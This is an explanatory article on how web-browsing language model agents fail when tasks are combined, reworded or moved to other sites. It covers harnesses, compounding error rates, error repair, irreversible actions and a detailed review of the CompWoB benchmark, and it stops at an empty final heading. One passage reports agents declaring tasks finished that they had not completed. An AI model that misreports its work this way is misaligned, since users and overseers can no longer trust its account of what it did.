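# Robustness and generalisation requirements for language model agents that automate tasks on the web

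## How a web agent carries out an instruction

A web agent is a language model that, together with the software around it, operates a web browser for a person. The person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites to carry it out. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, a web agent can book a hotel and charge the person's card. In older browser automation, a programmer scripted every click in advance, so one moved button could stop the whole run. A web agent chooses each click based on the current page, so it can attempt requests and sites that nobody programmed it for. How well it handles them depends partly on robustness, which is whether it still succeeds when the wording or website changes and across repeated runs, and partly on generalisation, which is whether it succeeds at tasks that its training and examples did not include.

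Take a traveller who types this:

> Check when my train reaches Lyon, find a hotel under 150 euros, make sure cancellation is free, book it, pay with my work card, and send Ana the confirmation.

The Lyon request has six parts. The first three only require looking things up. The last three are state-changing tasks, which alter something in the world: a room becomes unavailable, money leaves an account, and somebody receives a message. The order also matters, because the arrival time determines which night to book, the agent has to know the cancellation terms before it commits to a room, and there is no confirmation until the room is booked.

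The traveller probably did not notice how much the request leaves open. It gives no number of nights. The 150 euros could be the price per night or for the whole stay, with or without tourist tax. Lyon has more than one main station, the deadline for free cancellation differs between hotels, and the address book may hold two people called Ana. If the train is due at twenty past midnight, the booking has to start on the previous day. A request is underspecified if it omits or leaves ambiguous something the agent needs in order to do what the user wants. The agent can guess or ask the user a clarifying question.

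### The loop

Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, write the agent's work down as a loop. The agent π starts with an instruction g and a prompt c, the standing text that developers supply, such as worked examples. At step t it receives the current page sₜ and chooses an action from everything it has so far:

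aₜ = π(sₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, c, g)

The browser executes the action and produces the next page, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and the agent chooses again. An action in this setting is a click, a mouse movement or typing, applied to one element of the page, which the agent identifies by its number or its position in the page's code. The run ends when the page reaches a final state, such as after a click on a login button, or when the agent runs out of steps. A success function then returns 1 if the final result satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise.

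For the Lyon request, the first page might be the traveller's account with the rail company. The agent clicks on the list of trips and finds the arrival time on the page that loads. It then opens a hotel site, types "Lyon" into the search field, and works through dates, filters, room descriptions, a payment form and an email. This can easily take several dozen turns of the loop, each of which depends on the results of the earlier ones.

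The formula treats T as deterministic, so the same action on the same page always leads to the same next page. This is reasonable for a test page on a researcher's own computer but a poor fit for a hotel site, where somebody else can take the last room between the search and the booking.

A web agent can receive a page as HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot, or a combination of these. HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page, is complete but long and full of layout instructions. The accessibility tree, the outline of headings, fields and buttons that browsers build for screen readers, is much shorter but may lack anything that the site's developers forgot to label. A screenshot contains what a person would see, including details such as greyed-out dates, but the model has to work out where on the image to click. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, worked from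 screenshots of a virtual browser, according to the company's help page *ChatGPT agent*. Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, combines text from the page with screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

The form in which a model receives a web page can greatly affect how many tasks it completes. In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six imitation websites, including a rail ticket shop and a hotel search, and ran various models on the same 152 tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed between 74% and 76% of the tasks when it received a numbered tree of the page's elements along with screenshots, and 48% with screenshots alone. The software around the model also differed in other ways, so the form of the page may not account for the whole difference.

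In the formal version, the page or the step limit ends the run. Many current agents themselves signal that they are done, but they can do this too early or fail to do it after finishing. In one set-up that Emelyanov and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-luna declared all 152 tasks finished and had met the conditions of 59% of them. In another, Gemini-3.8-flash met the conditions of 87 tasks but ended 18 of those without signalling that it had finished. An agent booking a room for a traveller may book none if it stops too early, or two if it fails to register that it has already booked.

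### The harness

A language model produces only text, so it needs software, called the harness, to connect it to a browser. The harness opens pages, converts them into a form the model can process, trims them if they are too long, and translates an output such as "click element 14" into a real click. It also records earlier actions and stops the run at a step or time limit. Harnesses in commercial products can also include safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude in Chrome uses a classifier (a second, specialised model) that compares each action with the user's request before the action runs and blocks those that do not match. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a sign-in form that passes the password straight to the browser, so that the model never receives it.

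Scores for web agents often appear under the name of the model alone. The results from WebPageBench are a good reason to distrust that habit. They include three models that each ran in the same three open-source harnesses, with these success rates:

| Model | OpenManus | browser-use | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 82.2% | 71.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 59.2% | 70.4% | 62.5% |
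| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 71.1% | 78.9% | 45.4% |

The best harness for Gemini is the worst for GPT-5.6-luna. Gemini also worked differently across harnesses, averaging 7.8 steps per task in OpenManus and 131.7 in OpenHands, which gives the model page text but no screenshots. Emelyanov and colleagues ran each model-harness pair only once, so a difference of three or four points means little, but chance is unlikely to produce a 25-point gap over 152 tasks. A success rate therefore applies to a model and harness together, and a company that changes the harness is in effect giving users a different agent.

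### Products in December 2026

Most of the best-known web agents of 2025 have been withdrawn or renamed. OpenAI closed the website of Operator, its first web agent, and withdrew the successor, ChatGPT agent. It then announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that its browser, Atlas, would stop working on August 9, 2026. OpenAI now offers ChatGPT Work on most paid plans, with a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Google sells auto browse, a function of its Gemini assistant inside Chrome. At first only the two most expensive subscriptions included it, but McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported that it was extended in early December to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. Anthropic includes Claude in Chrome in every paid plan.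 Perplexity, a search company, offers the browser Comet. Since September, Comet users have needed paid credits before the agent will control the browser, a change that angered subscribers according to Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*. The newest products are agents that run continuously and handle ongoing work. Kanchwala (2026), in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, lists Perplexity's Teammates, each with its own browser, alongside OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet.

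All of these companies leave some of the checking to the user. Google, for example, shows a plan before auto browse starts. Its *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns of wrong clicks, wrong quantities, unauthorised purchases and confirmations of tasks that were not done.

### Three demands on one request

If an agent fails on the Lyon request, the failure could have at least three different causes, and each would need a different remedy.

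The agent may fail at a new combination of familiar tasks, even if it can read a ticket, search for a hotel, fill in a card form and send an email almost without fail when each comes alone. Short single tasks like these are base tasks, and a request that joins several of them is a combined task. Joining them adds work that none of them contains. For example, the agent must carry the arrival date from the rail site to the hotel site, and must still apply the 150-euro limit when it compares cancellation terms ten pages later. Compositional robustness means continuing to succeed when familiar tasks are joined, or when the user gives the parts in another order ("send Ana the confirmation once you have booked a hotel, but look up my train first"). Furuta and colleagues argue that developers cannot avoid the problem by preparing examples, because nobody can foresee every request.

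An agent's success may also depend on how a request is worded. A user could word the same booking request as "I need a room in Lyon for when my train gets in, 150 max, refundable; put it on the company card and forward Ana the confirmation". Prompt robustness is the success rate on reworded requests divided by the success rate on the originals. An agent that completes 80 of 100 original requests and 60 of the same 100 reworded has a prompt robustness of 75%. Handling every paraphrase does not solve underspecification, because the agent still does not know how many nights the traveller wants.

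The third cause is the website. Two hotel sites can ask for the same date in ways that require different actions. On WebPageBench's imitation rail site, for example, the tester can show the departure date as a pop-up calendar, where the agent selects the date with one click, or as a bare date field, where it has to convert "4 October 2026" to the required numeric format. The request and the conditions for success stay the same. Emelyanov and colleagues produced 87 variants of their tasks through such changes, but their published scores do not separate the variants from the originals, so they cannot yet be used to measure how a changed control affects performance. OpenAI warns that a public website may block an automated browser even though it works normally when the same user browses by hand. Some sites, by contrast, offer tools that ChatGPT can use in place of ordinary browsing, according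 to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

A test that changes the combination, the wording and the site together can show that an agent is unreliable, but it can hardly show why. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one of them and keep the other two fixed.

### How testers judge success

The most direct method is to check the final state. After the run, a program queries the site's database to verify that there is one booking, for the right night, at no more than 150 euros, with free cancellation, on the right card. This check is exact and easy to repeat, but it requires access to the site's data. It also covers only what remains at the end, so an agent that booked two rooms and then cancelled one could pass.

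Emelyanov and colleagues capture more of the agent's route by having their sites log each meaningful event. Buying a rail ticket, for instance, has seven conditions, from choosing the departure city to paying successfully, and an agent that picks the wrong fare meets six of them but scores zero. The method ignores the order in which conditions are met, so it cannot by itself express a rule that matters to the traveller, such as "read the cancellation terms before booking".

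When testers cannot access the site's data, they can use another language model as a judge. The judge receives the record of the run, often screenshots and the agent's final message, and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. This works on almost any website, but the judge makes errors, and Emelyanov and colleagues know of no work that establishes how reliable such judges are outside English.

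A rubric splits the request into requirements, and a person or a model marks each one. For the Lyon request, these might be the night, the price, the cancellation terms, the card, the message to Ana, and no unrequested purchases. An agent that meets five of the six scores 83% under the rubric and 0% under an all-or-nothing rule. Which score is fairer depends on which requirement the agent missed. 83% seems about right if the confirmation went to the wrong Ana, but it is too high if the room turns out to be non-refundable and the trip falls through.

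How testers judge an agent tends to depend on the kind of site. Simulated sites are small artificial pages made for testing. Replicated sites are working imitations of real shops or booking services, which researchers host themselves. On both, the tester controls the data and can check it with a program, and the agent can make purchases without anyone losing money. Live sites are those on the public web. They have real clutter and real changes, but their content also drifts from week to week, they have defences against automated visitors, and the tester usually has to rely on a judge.

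The standard early test was MiniWoB, a set of simulated web tasks that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2017, such as ticking the right checkboxes, filling in a password form or closing a dialog window. Furuta and colleagues report that a MiniWoB task takes 3.6 steps on average, compared with 7.7 in Mind2Web, a collection of tasks from real websites. People complete 93.5% of the MiniWoB tasks. By 2023 an agent called Synapse had reached 98.5%, so agents had overtaken people on short, single, familiar tasks. Synapse converts the page and the request into a structured form before the model chooses an action. However, it relied on prompts that its developers had specialised for each kind of MiniWoB task, and it had none for a request that combines other tasks, such as booking a train and a hotel.

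## Why success falls as a request gains parts

Suppose a web agent completes each of the six parts of the Lyon request 95% of the time. Suppose also that one failed part fails the whole request, and that a failure in one part makes failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing everything is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 73.5%

An agent that gets 19 parts in 20 right therefore gets about one six-part request in four wrong. If the traveller makes four such requests, the chance that all four succeed is about 29%. When n parts each succeed with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. To complete the six-part request 95% of the time, the agent needs a p of about 0.991, or fewer than one failure in a hundred parts.

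By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in per-step accuracy lets an agent complete much longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for H, the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s, and get H ≈ ln s / ln p. At s = 50%, H is about 14 steps for an agent with a p of 0.95 and about 69 for one with a p of 0.99. That four-point difference would hardly stand out on a leaderboard, but it makes the feasible task about five times as long.

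Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes a constant, independent success rate and an agent that never corrects itself. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds the condition that each part must be as likely to succeed inside the joined task as it is alone.

### A half-life for agents

Counting parts is somewhat arbitrary, since paying for a room could be one part or five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses length instead. His data come from METR, a research organisation that timed people on 170 software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine-learning tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. Ord proposed that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive sample:

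S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long.

The exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though Ord had not yet made a formal statistical comparison. It fits less well on short tasks, where agents fail more often than it predicts. If the risk of failure were constant, an agent would reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

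Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change with task length. The curve's shape parameter κ equals 1 if the risk is constant and is below 1 if the risk falls. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of constant risk.

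The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. According to Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, METR's 50% horizon passed 16 hours in 2026. Starting from 16 hours, the two curves give these maximum task lengths:

| Required success rate | Constant risk | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 42 min |
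| 99% | 14 min | 50 s |

Hamilton's curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Nobody can yet tell from these data how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

Researchers also disagree about what a falling risk means. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of this kind cannot show that an agent's risk of failing falls as it gets further into a task. Suppose the risk per minute is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes then come from the low-risk kind, so the average curve flattens just as it would if the risk fell during each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

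It is uncertain how far any of this applies to web requests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis any benchmark where human time predicts success too weakly, and one awkward calendar can make an agent fail at a booking that takes a person two minutes. For web agents, pⁿ is more useful than human time because a tester can measure each part separately.

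### The composition gap

The composition gap is the amount by which success on a combined task falls short of what success on its parts predicts:

gap = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) − P

The p's are the success rates on each part alone, and P is the measured success rate on the combined task. If all the p's are equal, the first term is pⁿ. An agent that completes each part of the Lyon request 95% of the time and the whole request 55% of the time has a gap of 18.5 percentage points. The fall from 95% to 73.5% comes from multiplying the rates for the parts and does not count towards the gap.

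Press and colleagues use a similar term, the "compositionality gap", in research on reasoning. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes it as the difference between a model's success on separate sub-tasks and its success on the task built from them. This difference includes the loss that comes from multiplying the sub-tasks' success rates, so the two gaps are not interchangeable.

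The size of a large composition gap helps identify its cause. If each of the six parts still fails in only 5% of runs when joined, then at most 30% of runs can contain a failure, even if no two failures occur in the same run. The whole request would then succeed at least 70% of the time, so the gap could not exceed 3.5 points. If failures cluster in the same runs, success on the whole request rises above 73.5%, to as much as 95%. A gap of 18.5 points must therefore mean that the parts became harder once joined, or that the agent failed at joining them, for example at carrying over the arrival date. Five such hand-overs at 99% each would by themselves lower the Lyon figure from 73.5% to 69.9%.

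A tester cannot tell from an average success rate on single tasks how often an agent will complete those tasks in combination, because the agent ran each one alone, from a fresh page and with nothing else to keep track of. Two agents that both average 95% could complete 73% and 40% of the same combined tasks. The average is not even enough to compute the baseline, which is the product of the success rates of the parts. If five parts always succeed and one succeeds 70% of the time, the average is 95% but the product is 70%. A tester who used 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, as the baseline would report a gap of 3.5 points where there was none. The tester needs the rate for each part and must also run the combined task, as Furuta and colleagues did when they joined MiniWoB tasks and saw success drop sharply.

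### How parts get harder when joined

In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested whether merely sharing a prompt makes tasks harder. For each model, they picked questions it had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked alone, then put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. With ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's per-question accuracy fell by about seven percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

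Their explanation is that the models reason less about each question when a prompt contains more questions. In the open models, whose reasoning they could measure, the reasoning per question fell roughly in proportion to k^−0.54, where k is the number of questions. A question that shares a prompt with nine others thus gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The models could still answer questions that need little reasoning, but they began to fail on those that need a lot.

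Over the whole question set, Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points with six questions per prompt, but small losses compound across the parts of a request. If success on each part of the Lyon request fell by 0.9 points, success on the whole request would fall from 73.5% to 69.4%. A seven-point loss per part would reduce it to 46.4%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the questions were unrelated and the model answered them all in one response, whereas a web agent can reason afresh on every page.

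Zhao found a similar effect in chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous result. The small open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at 24 steps and at 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the shared steps fell by 31.5 points when the chain doubled from 48 to 96 steps. Neither experiment involved a browser, but a web agent is in a comparable position when it reads a long hotel page while keeping track of five other instructions, and the page usually adds far more than 144 tokens.

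### Repairing errors

The calculation so far assumes that the agent never corrects an error. Let r be the share of failed parts that the agent later notices and fixes. Each part then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r, and the whole request succeeds with probability (p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) estimate how often agents repair their errors. They marked each error in 1,259 recorded runs and noted whether the agent fixed it unaided. On web tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 repaired 32.8% of its errors. On OSWorld, a set of desktop and browser tasks, three other models together repaired 54.8%. Using these rates in the formula raises the Lyon figure from 73.5% to 81.5% and 87.2% respectively.

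But that is too generous, because the 95% for each part already reflects any errors the agent corrected before the part ended. Many of the corrections that Duan and colleagues counted were quick, with a median of three steps on web tasks. To do better than pⁿ, an agent has to repair errors in parts it has already finished, for example by noticing on the payment page that the room is for the wrong night.

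Late repairs seem to be much rarer. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents on office-style computer tasks that averaged more than 60 steps. They located the decisive error in each run, restored the computer to a point between 0 and 25 steps after it, and let the agent continue. Over four-fifths of the errors were misreadings, bad plans or wrong decisions about when to stop, which produce no error message, and 60% of these became apparent only at the final step. GPT 5.5 rescued 21.7% of the restored runs and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%. No agent rescued a run restored 25 steps after the error. By then, the screenshot showing the mistake was no longer among the 20 most recent, which were all the agents could see.

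An r of 0.22 would give the Lyon request a success rate of about 79%. The true benefit could be higher, because Hu and colleagues started only from runs the agents had failed, which excludes the errors that agents fix most easily. It could also be lower, because an agent that misreads the arrival time early on may take dozens more steps before anything on screen contradicts it.

An agent can fix an error and still fail the task. In the financial-modelling tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50% of the tasks where it had made any, and finished 45% correctly. MiniMax M2.5 fixed errors almost as often, in 47%, but finished only 9% correctly. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Easier tasks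 probably account for part of that difference. Because agents completed some tasks without repairing any of their errors, some errors must be harmless, which the all-or-nothing baseline does not account for.

An uncorrected mistake can also cause more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns, the model made more mistakes in later turns. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so it probably matters less for current agents than it did for those of 2023 and 2024.

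Developers can also build recovery into the harness. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that can return to an earlier page and try another route. About 40% of its successes on WebArena, a set of replicated websites, needed at least one such return. The equivalent mechanism in *BEAP-Agent* (2026) returned to a valid state in 65.5% of attempts.

### Retries, and what an agent cannot retry

Retrying helps most when the agent retries each failed part separately. With a p of 0.95 and one retry, a part succeeds 99.75% of the time, and six such parts all succeed 98.5% of the time. If the agent instead repeats the whole request after a failure, it succeeds 93.0% of the time, because a single run must get all six parts right. Both figures assume that the agent recognises its failure and that the second attempt is independent of the first. The attempts may not be independent, since an agent that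 misreads a date format once is likely to misread it again.

Retries require that a failed attempt has no lasting effects, which is usually true of a search but may not be true of a purchase. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) contrasts adding an item to a cart, which a shopping agent can easily undo, with placing an order, which it can reverse only through an expensive return. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that someone can remedy at a cost, and actions that no one can remedy. A better model or prompt may prevent a mistaken action but cannot make it easier to undo. That requires changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a free-cancellation option or leaving irreversible steps until last.

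In the Lyon request, the agent can safely repeat the three lookups, but retrying the booking, payment or email may produce a duplicate room, charge or message. If the agent retries each lookup once and nothing else, the request succeeds about 85% of the time, and nearly all the remaining failures occur in the booking, payment or email. If the agent misreads the arrival time and notices before booking, it can correct the mistake by checking the ticket again. If it notices only after paying and emailing Ana, she already has the wrong confirmation, and the traveller depends on the hotel's cancellation terms.

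## The CompWoB experiments: joining tasks that agents could already do

In 2023 Furuta and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Tokyo, combined MiniWoB tasks into a benchmark called CompWoB (compositional MiniWoB) to test whether agents that could do the tasks separately could also do them together. They first presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, as *Language Model Agents Suffer from Compositional Decision Making*, and a longer version later went through peer review on OpenReview. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small specialised models, all long since superseded, so their success rates don't show what current agents can do. Later experiments on combined tasks still build on the benchmark's design.

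### How the combined tasks work

Furuta and colleagues wanted to find failures caused by combining tasks. The realistic benchmarks of the time were unsuitable because agents completed only 5–10% of tasks in Mind2Web and about 15% in WebArena, so an agent that failed a combined task might simply have been unable to do one of its parts. On MiniWoB, the best agents already matched or beat people, so there was little doubt that they could do the individual tasks.

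The researchers first averaged the success rates of earlier agents on 65 MiniWoB tasks and sorted the tasks by difficulty. "Easy" tasks had an average of at least 80%, and "medium" tasks 60–80%. They then drew combinations at random, threw out those that could not work or that resembled nothing on a real website, and kept 50:

| Kind of combined task | Number |
|---|---|
| Two easy parts | 20 |
| Three easy parts | 10 |
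| Four to eight easy parts | 5 |
| Easy parts spread over more than one page | 5 |
| One easy and one medium part | 10 |

CompWoB's 50 tasks are a small sample of the possible combinations. MiniWoB has about 104 tasks, which can be combined in twos and threes in more than 185,000 ways, but each task has its own self-contained code, so the researchers had to build every combination by hand. Only three of the 50 have more than five parts. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) later addressed this shortage with an extended version, CompWoB+.

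In one of the three-part tasks, the agent has to tick certain checkboxes, fill in a password form and close a dialog window. Furuta and colleagues liken this to the login page of an online bank, with terms to accept and a pop-up. The benchmark links the instructions for the parts with "and then" and puts their HTML next to each other. Templates supply new names and passwords for each run, and the page elements vary too. On average, a CompWoB task takes 7.2 steps, twice as many as a MiniWoB task and almost as many as a Mind2Web task. Its instruction averages 37 tokens, compared with 8.5 in MiniWoB.

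An agent gets no credit for completing only part of a task. For example, if a task requires logging in and then writing an email, the page lets the agent write the email without a successful login, but the run then scores zero.

### Agents without preparation

No agent saw a combined task in its training data or prompt before the test. Furuta and colleagues chose this setup because developers cannot prepare for every request, and users should not have to find a working prompt by trial and error. Someone who uses a web agent as a service can normally type a request but cannot edit the standing prompt behind it. The test therefore simulates a finished product receiving an unfamiliar request.

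Three of the agents were prompted agents, which give a general-purpose language model worked examples but no further training. All three used GPT-3.5 in the main experiment.

In Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), the model first writes a plan for the whole request, then looks for errors in the plan and rewrites it. Before each action, the model adapts the action to the current page and corrects its format so that the browser can execute it. These tests used one round of criticism for the plan and three rounds of corrections for each action.

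AdaPlanner writes its plan as a short Python program. If an action produces an error, AdaPlanner rewrites the rest of the program and continues from there.

Synapse, the agent that reached 98.5% on MiniWoB, relies on reducing the page's HTML to a simple list and rephrasing the request as concrete steps. For example, it turns an instruction to pick a date into a specific number of clicks on the calendar's back button.

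The other three agents were finetuned. Finetuning means training an existing model further on examples of the work it will do, here several hundred thousand recorded runs of single MiniWoB tasks. These models had up to 3 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. WebGUM and HTML-T5 already existed. Furuta and colleagues trained the third, HTML-T5++, for this study, and some of them had also worked on the other two. So they were comparing their own agents with other people's, although they kept the other developers' prompts and settings almost unchanged.

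HTML-T5++ was meant to correct an imbalance in the data used to train HTML-T5. The developers of that dataset had let an agent attempt each task 10,000 times and kept only the successful runs, which left thousands of demonstrations of clicking a button and very few of choosing a date. Furuta and colleagues used Synapse to record 77,000 more runs of 16 tasks that were short of data, which raised success on MiniWoB from 85.6% to 94.1%. They then deleted half of the runs of easy tasks. This removed 142,000 runs, a third of the enlarged dataset, and success rose again to 95.2%, slightly above the human average. Most of the gain thus came from the extra demonstrations.

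### The drop

Each agent attempted each combined task 100 times. These are the success rates, with the results for reversed instructions, which the agents attempted in a separate test:

| Agent | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Combined, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | 90.6% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| AdaPlanner | 92.9% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Synapse | 98.5% | 25.4% | 16.0% |
| *Average of the prompted agents* | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
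| HTML-T5 | 85.6% | 56.6% | 29.7% |
| HTML-T5++ | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |
| *Average of the finetuned agents, with WebGUM* | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

Single-task scores would have been a poor guide to choosing an agent. Among the individual agents in the table, HTML-T5 had the lowest single-task score and Synapse the highest, yet HTML-T5 completed about twice as many combined tasks as Synapse.

Very little of the drop comes from failures on individual parts adding up. If a prompted agent completed every part 94% of the time, multiplying those rates would give a success rate of about 85% on these 50 tasks, because most have only two or three parts. The prompted agents averaged 24.9%. The 94% is an average over all of MiniWoB, which includes harder tasks than most of those in CompWoB, so the expected rate is probably higher than 85% and the gap between expected and actual rates larger.

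The calculation is more exact for HTML-T5++, because Furuta and colleagues list its success rate on each base task. Forty of the combined tasks consist only of easy parts, and HTML-T5++ had a success rate of 100%, rounded to the nearest point, on each part. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 100% on the combined tasks, but HTML-T5++ completed 64%, a composition gap of 36 points.

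The failures were also uneven across tasks, which the average doesn't show. HTML-T5++ succeeded in every run of a task that joined closing a dialog, clicking two buttons in order and filling in a password form. When ticking checkboxes replaced closing the dialog, it succeeded in one run out of 100. On the task that resembles a bank's login page, it never succeeded. RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse all scored zero on a two-part task in which the agent clicks an element of a given type and then fills in a password form, while HTML-T5++ completed that task 81% of the time. Something about certain combinations made an agent fail nearly every time, so retrying would hardly have helped. Occasional independent slips would not produce such uneven results.

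### One failed run

A run by RCI shows how an agent can make several errors within a few clicks. The instruction was to click button ONE, then button TWO, then select three checkboxes labelled whX, 1Nk and fUK3 and click Submit. The correct solution has six actions.

RCI did not click button ONE. It first tried to type into button TWO, which does nothing because a button does not accept text. It then ticked the three correct boxes and a fourth, gSm, that the instruction did not mention, and clicked Submit. The run scored zero. A rubric with one mark for each requested action would have given RCI four out of six, perhaps with a deduction for the extra box.

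All three prompted agents skipped steps in this way, which Furuta and colleagues attribute to the longer instructions. They also found many runs in which the agent confused clicking with typing or gave the wrong address for an element. For instance, AdaPlanner had to enter a password in two fields, but typed it twice without first clicking on either field.

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 reduced the skipped steps. RCI's success rate on combined tasks rose from 28.7% to 56.0%, and Synapse's from 25.4% to 41.4%. AdaPlanner switched to text-davinci-003, which was better at writing code, and went from 20.6% to 29.5%. The remaining errors were often small. In one run with GPT-4, RCI had to click a button labelled "submit" but looked for one labelled "Submit". The agents could identify elements by their exact text, so RCI missed the button because of the capital letter. This failure reflects how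 the harness addresses elements more than whether GPT-4 understood a two-part request.

GPT-4 did not help equally with every kind of combination:

| Kind of combined task | RCI, GPT-3.5 | RCI, GPT-4 | HTML-T5++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two easy parts | 46.9% | 71.5% | 73.9% |
| Three easy parts | 29.7% | 57.0% | 53.1% |
| Four to eight easy parts | 22.2% | 58.4% | 41.0% |
| More than one page | 0% | 11.6% | 69.8% |
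| One easy and one medium part | 8.8% | 45.0% | 51.1% |

With GPT-4, RCI did as well on tasks with four to eight parts as on tasks with three. Extra parts may still make tasks harder for it, because the longest tasks consist almost entirely of simple clicks, while several of the three-part tasks include a password form. The kind of part can evidently matter as much as the number. RCI's worst results came when the parts were on different pages, possibly because it writes its plan at the beginning, before it has seen the second page. HTML-T5++ has no such plan and chooses each action from the current page. But only five tasks had parts on different pages, and HTML-T5++'s success rate on them ranged from 13% to 100%.

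### The same requests in reverse order

For each of the 50 combined tasks, Furuta and colleagues wrote a second instruction that has the same meaning but names the first action last. "Do A, then B" becomes "Do B after A", a wording people often use. One example is "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button".

Average success fell from 24.9% to 18.0% for the prompted agents and from 54.8% to 31.0% for the finetuned ones. Furuta and colleagues conclude from these falls of 6.9 and 23.8 points that prompted agents cope better with a change of order. They do, but the difference in points overstates their advantage because they started with a much lower success rate. In terms of prompt robustness, the prompted agents kept 72% of their success and the finetuned agents 57%. RCI with GPT-4 fell from 56.0% to 43.5%, keeping 78%.

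Some individual drops were much larger than the averages. On a task that joined clicking a button and closing a dialog, HTML-T5++ succeeded in 97% of runs with the normal instruction and 3% with the reversed one, although the page and the correct actions were the same. RCI with GPT-3.5 fell only from 94% to 81% on that task. AdaPlanner lost only 1.7 points overall and gained four points on tasks with two easy parts.

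The likely explanation is that the agents had learned to carry out instructions from left to right. Every example in the RCI and Synapse prompts named the actions in the order to perform them, and the demonstrations for the finetuned agents came from the same single tasks. An agent can score very well on such data without learning what "after" means, and its MiniWoB results would not reveal this.

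AdaPlanner made a different kind of error on a reversed instruction. It had to select the option OkRi7 after clicking a button marked "previous". It correctly clicked the button first, but the run failed because it then typed "OkRi7" instead of clicking that option. Failures on reversed instructions therefore don't always come from misreading the order.

Misreading the order does not always matter outside the test. Synapse had to enter a password in two fields, then select an option and click Submit. It selected the option before entering the passwords. If all its actions worked, it submitted the same form contents as the correct plan would have. On many real forms, nobody would notice the difference. In the Lyon request, though, an agent that books a room before checking the train may book the wrong night. We cannot tell from CompWoB how often agents confuse the order when the mistake would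 harm the user.

### What made a combination hard

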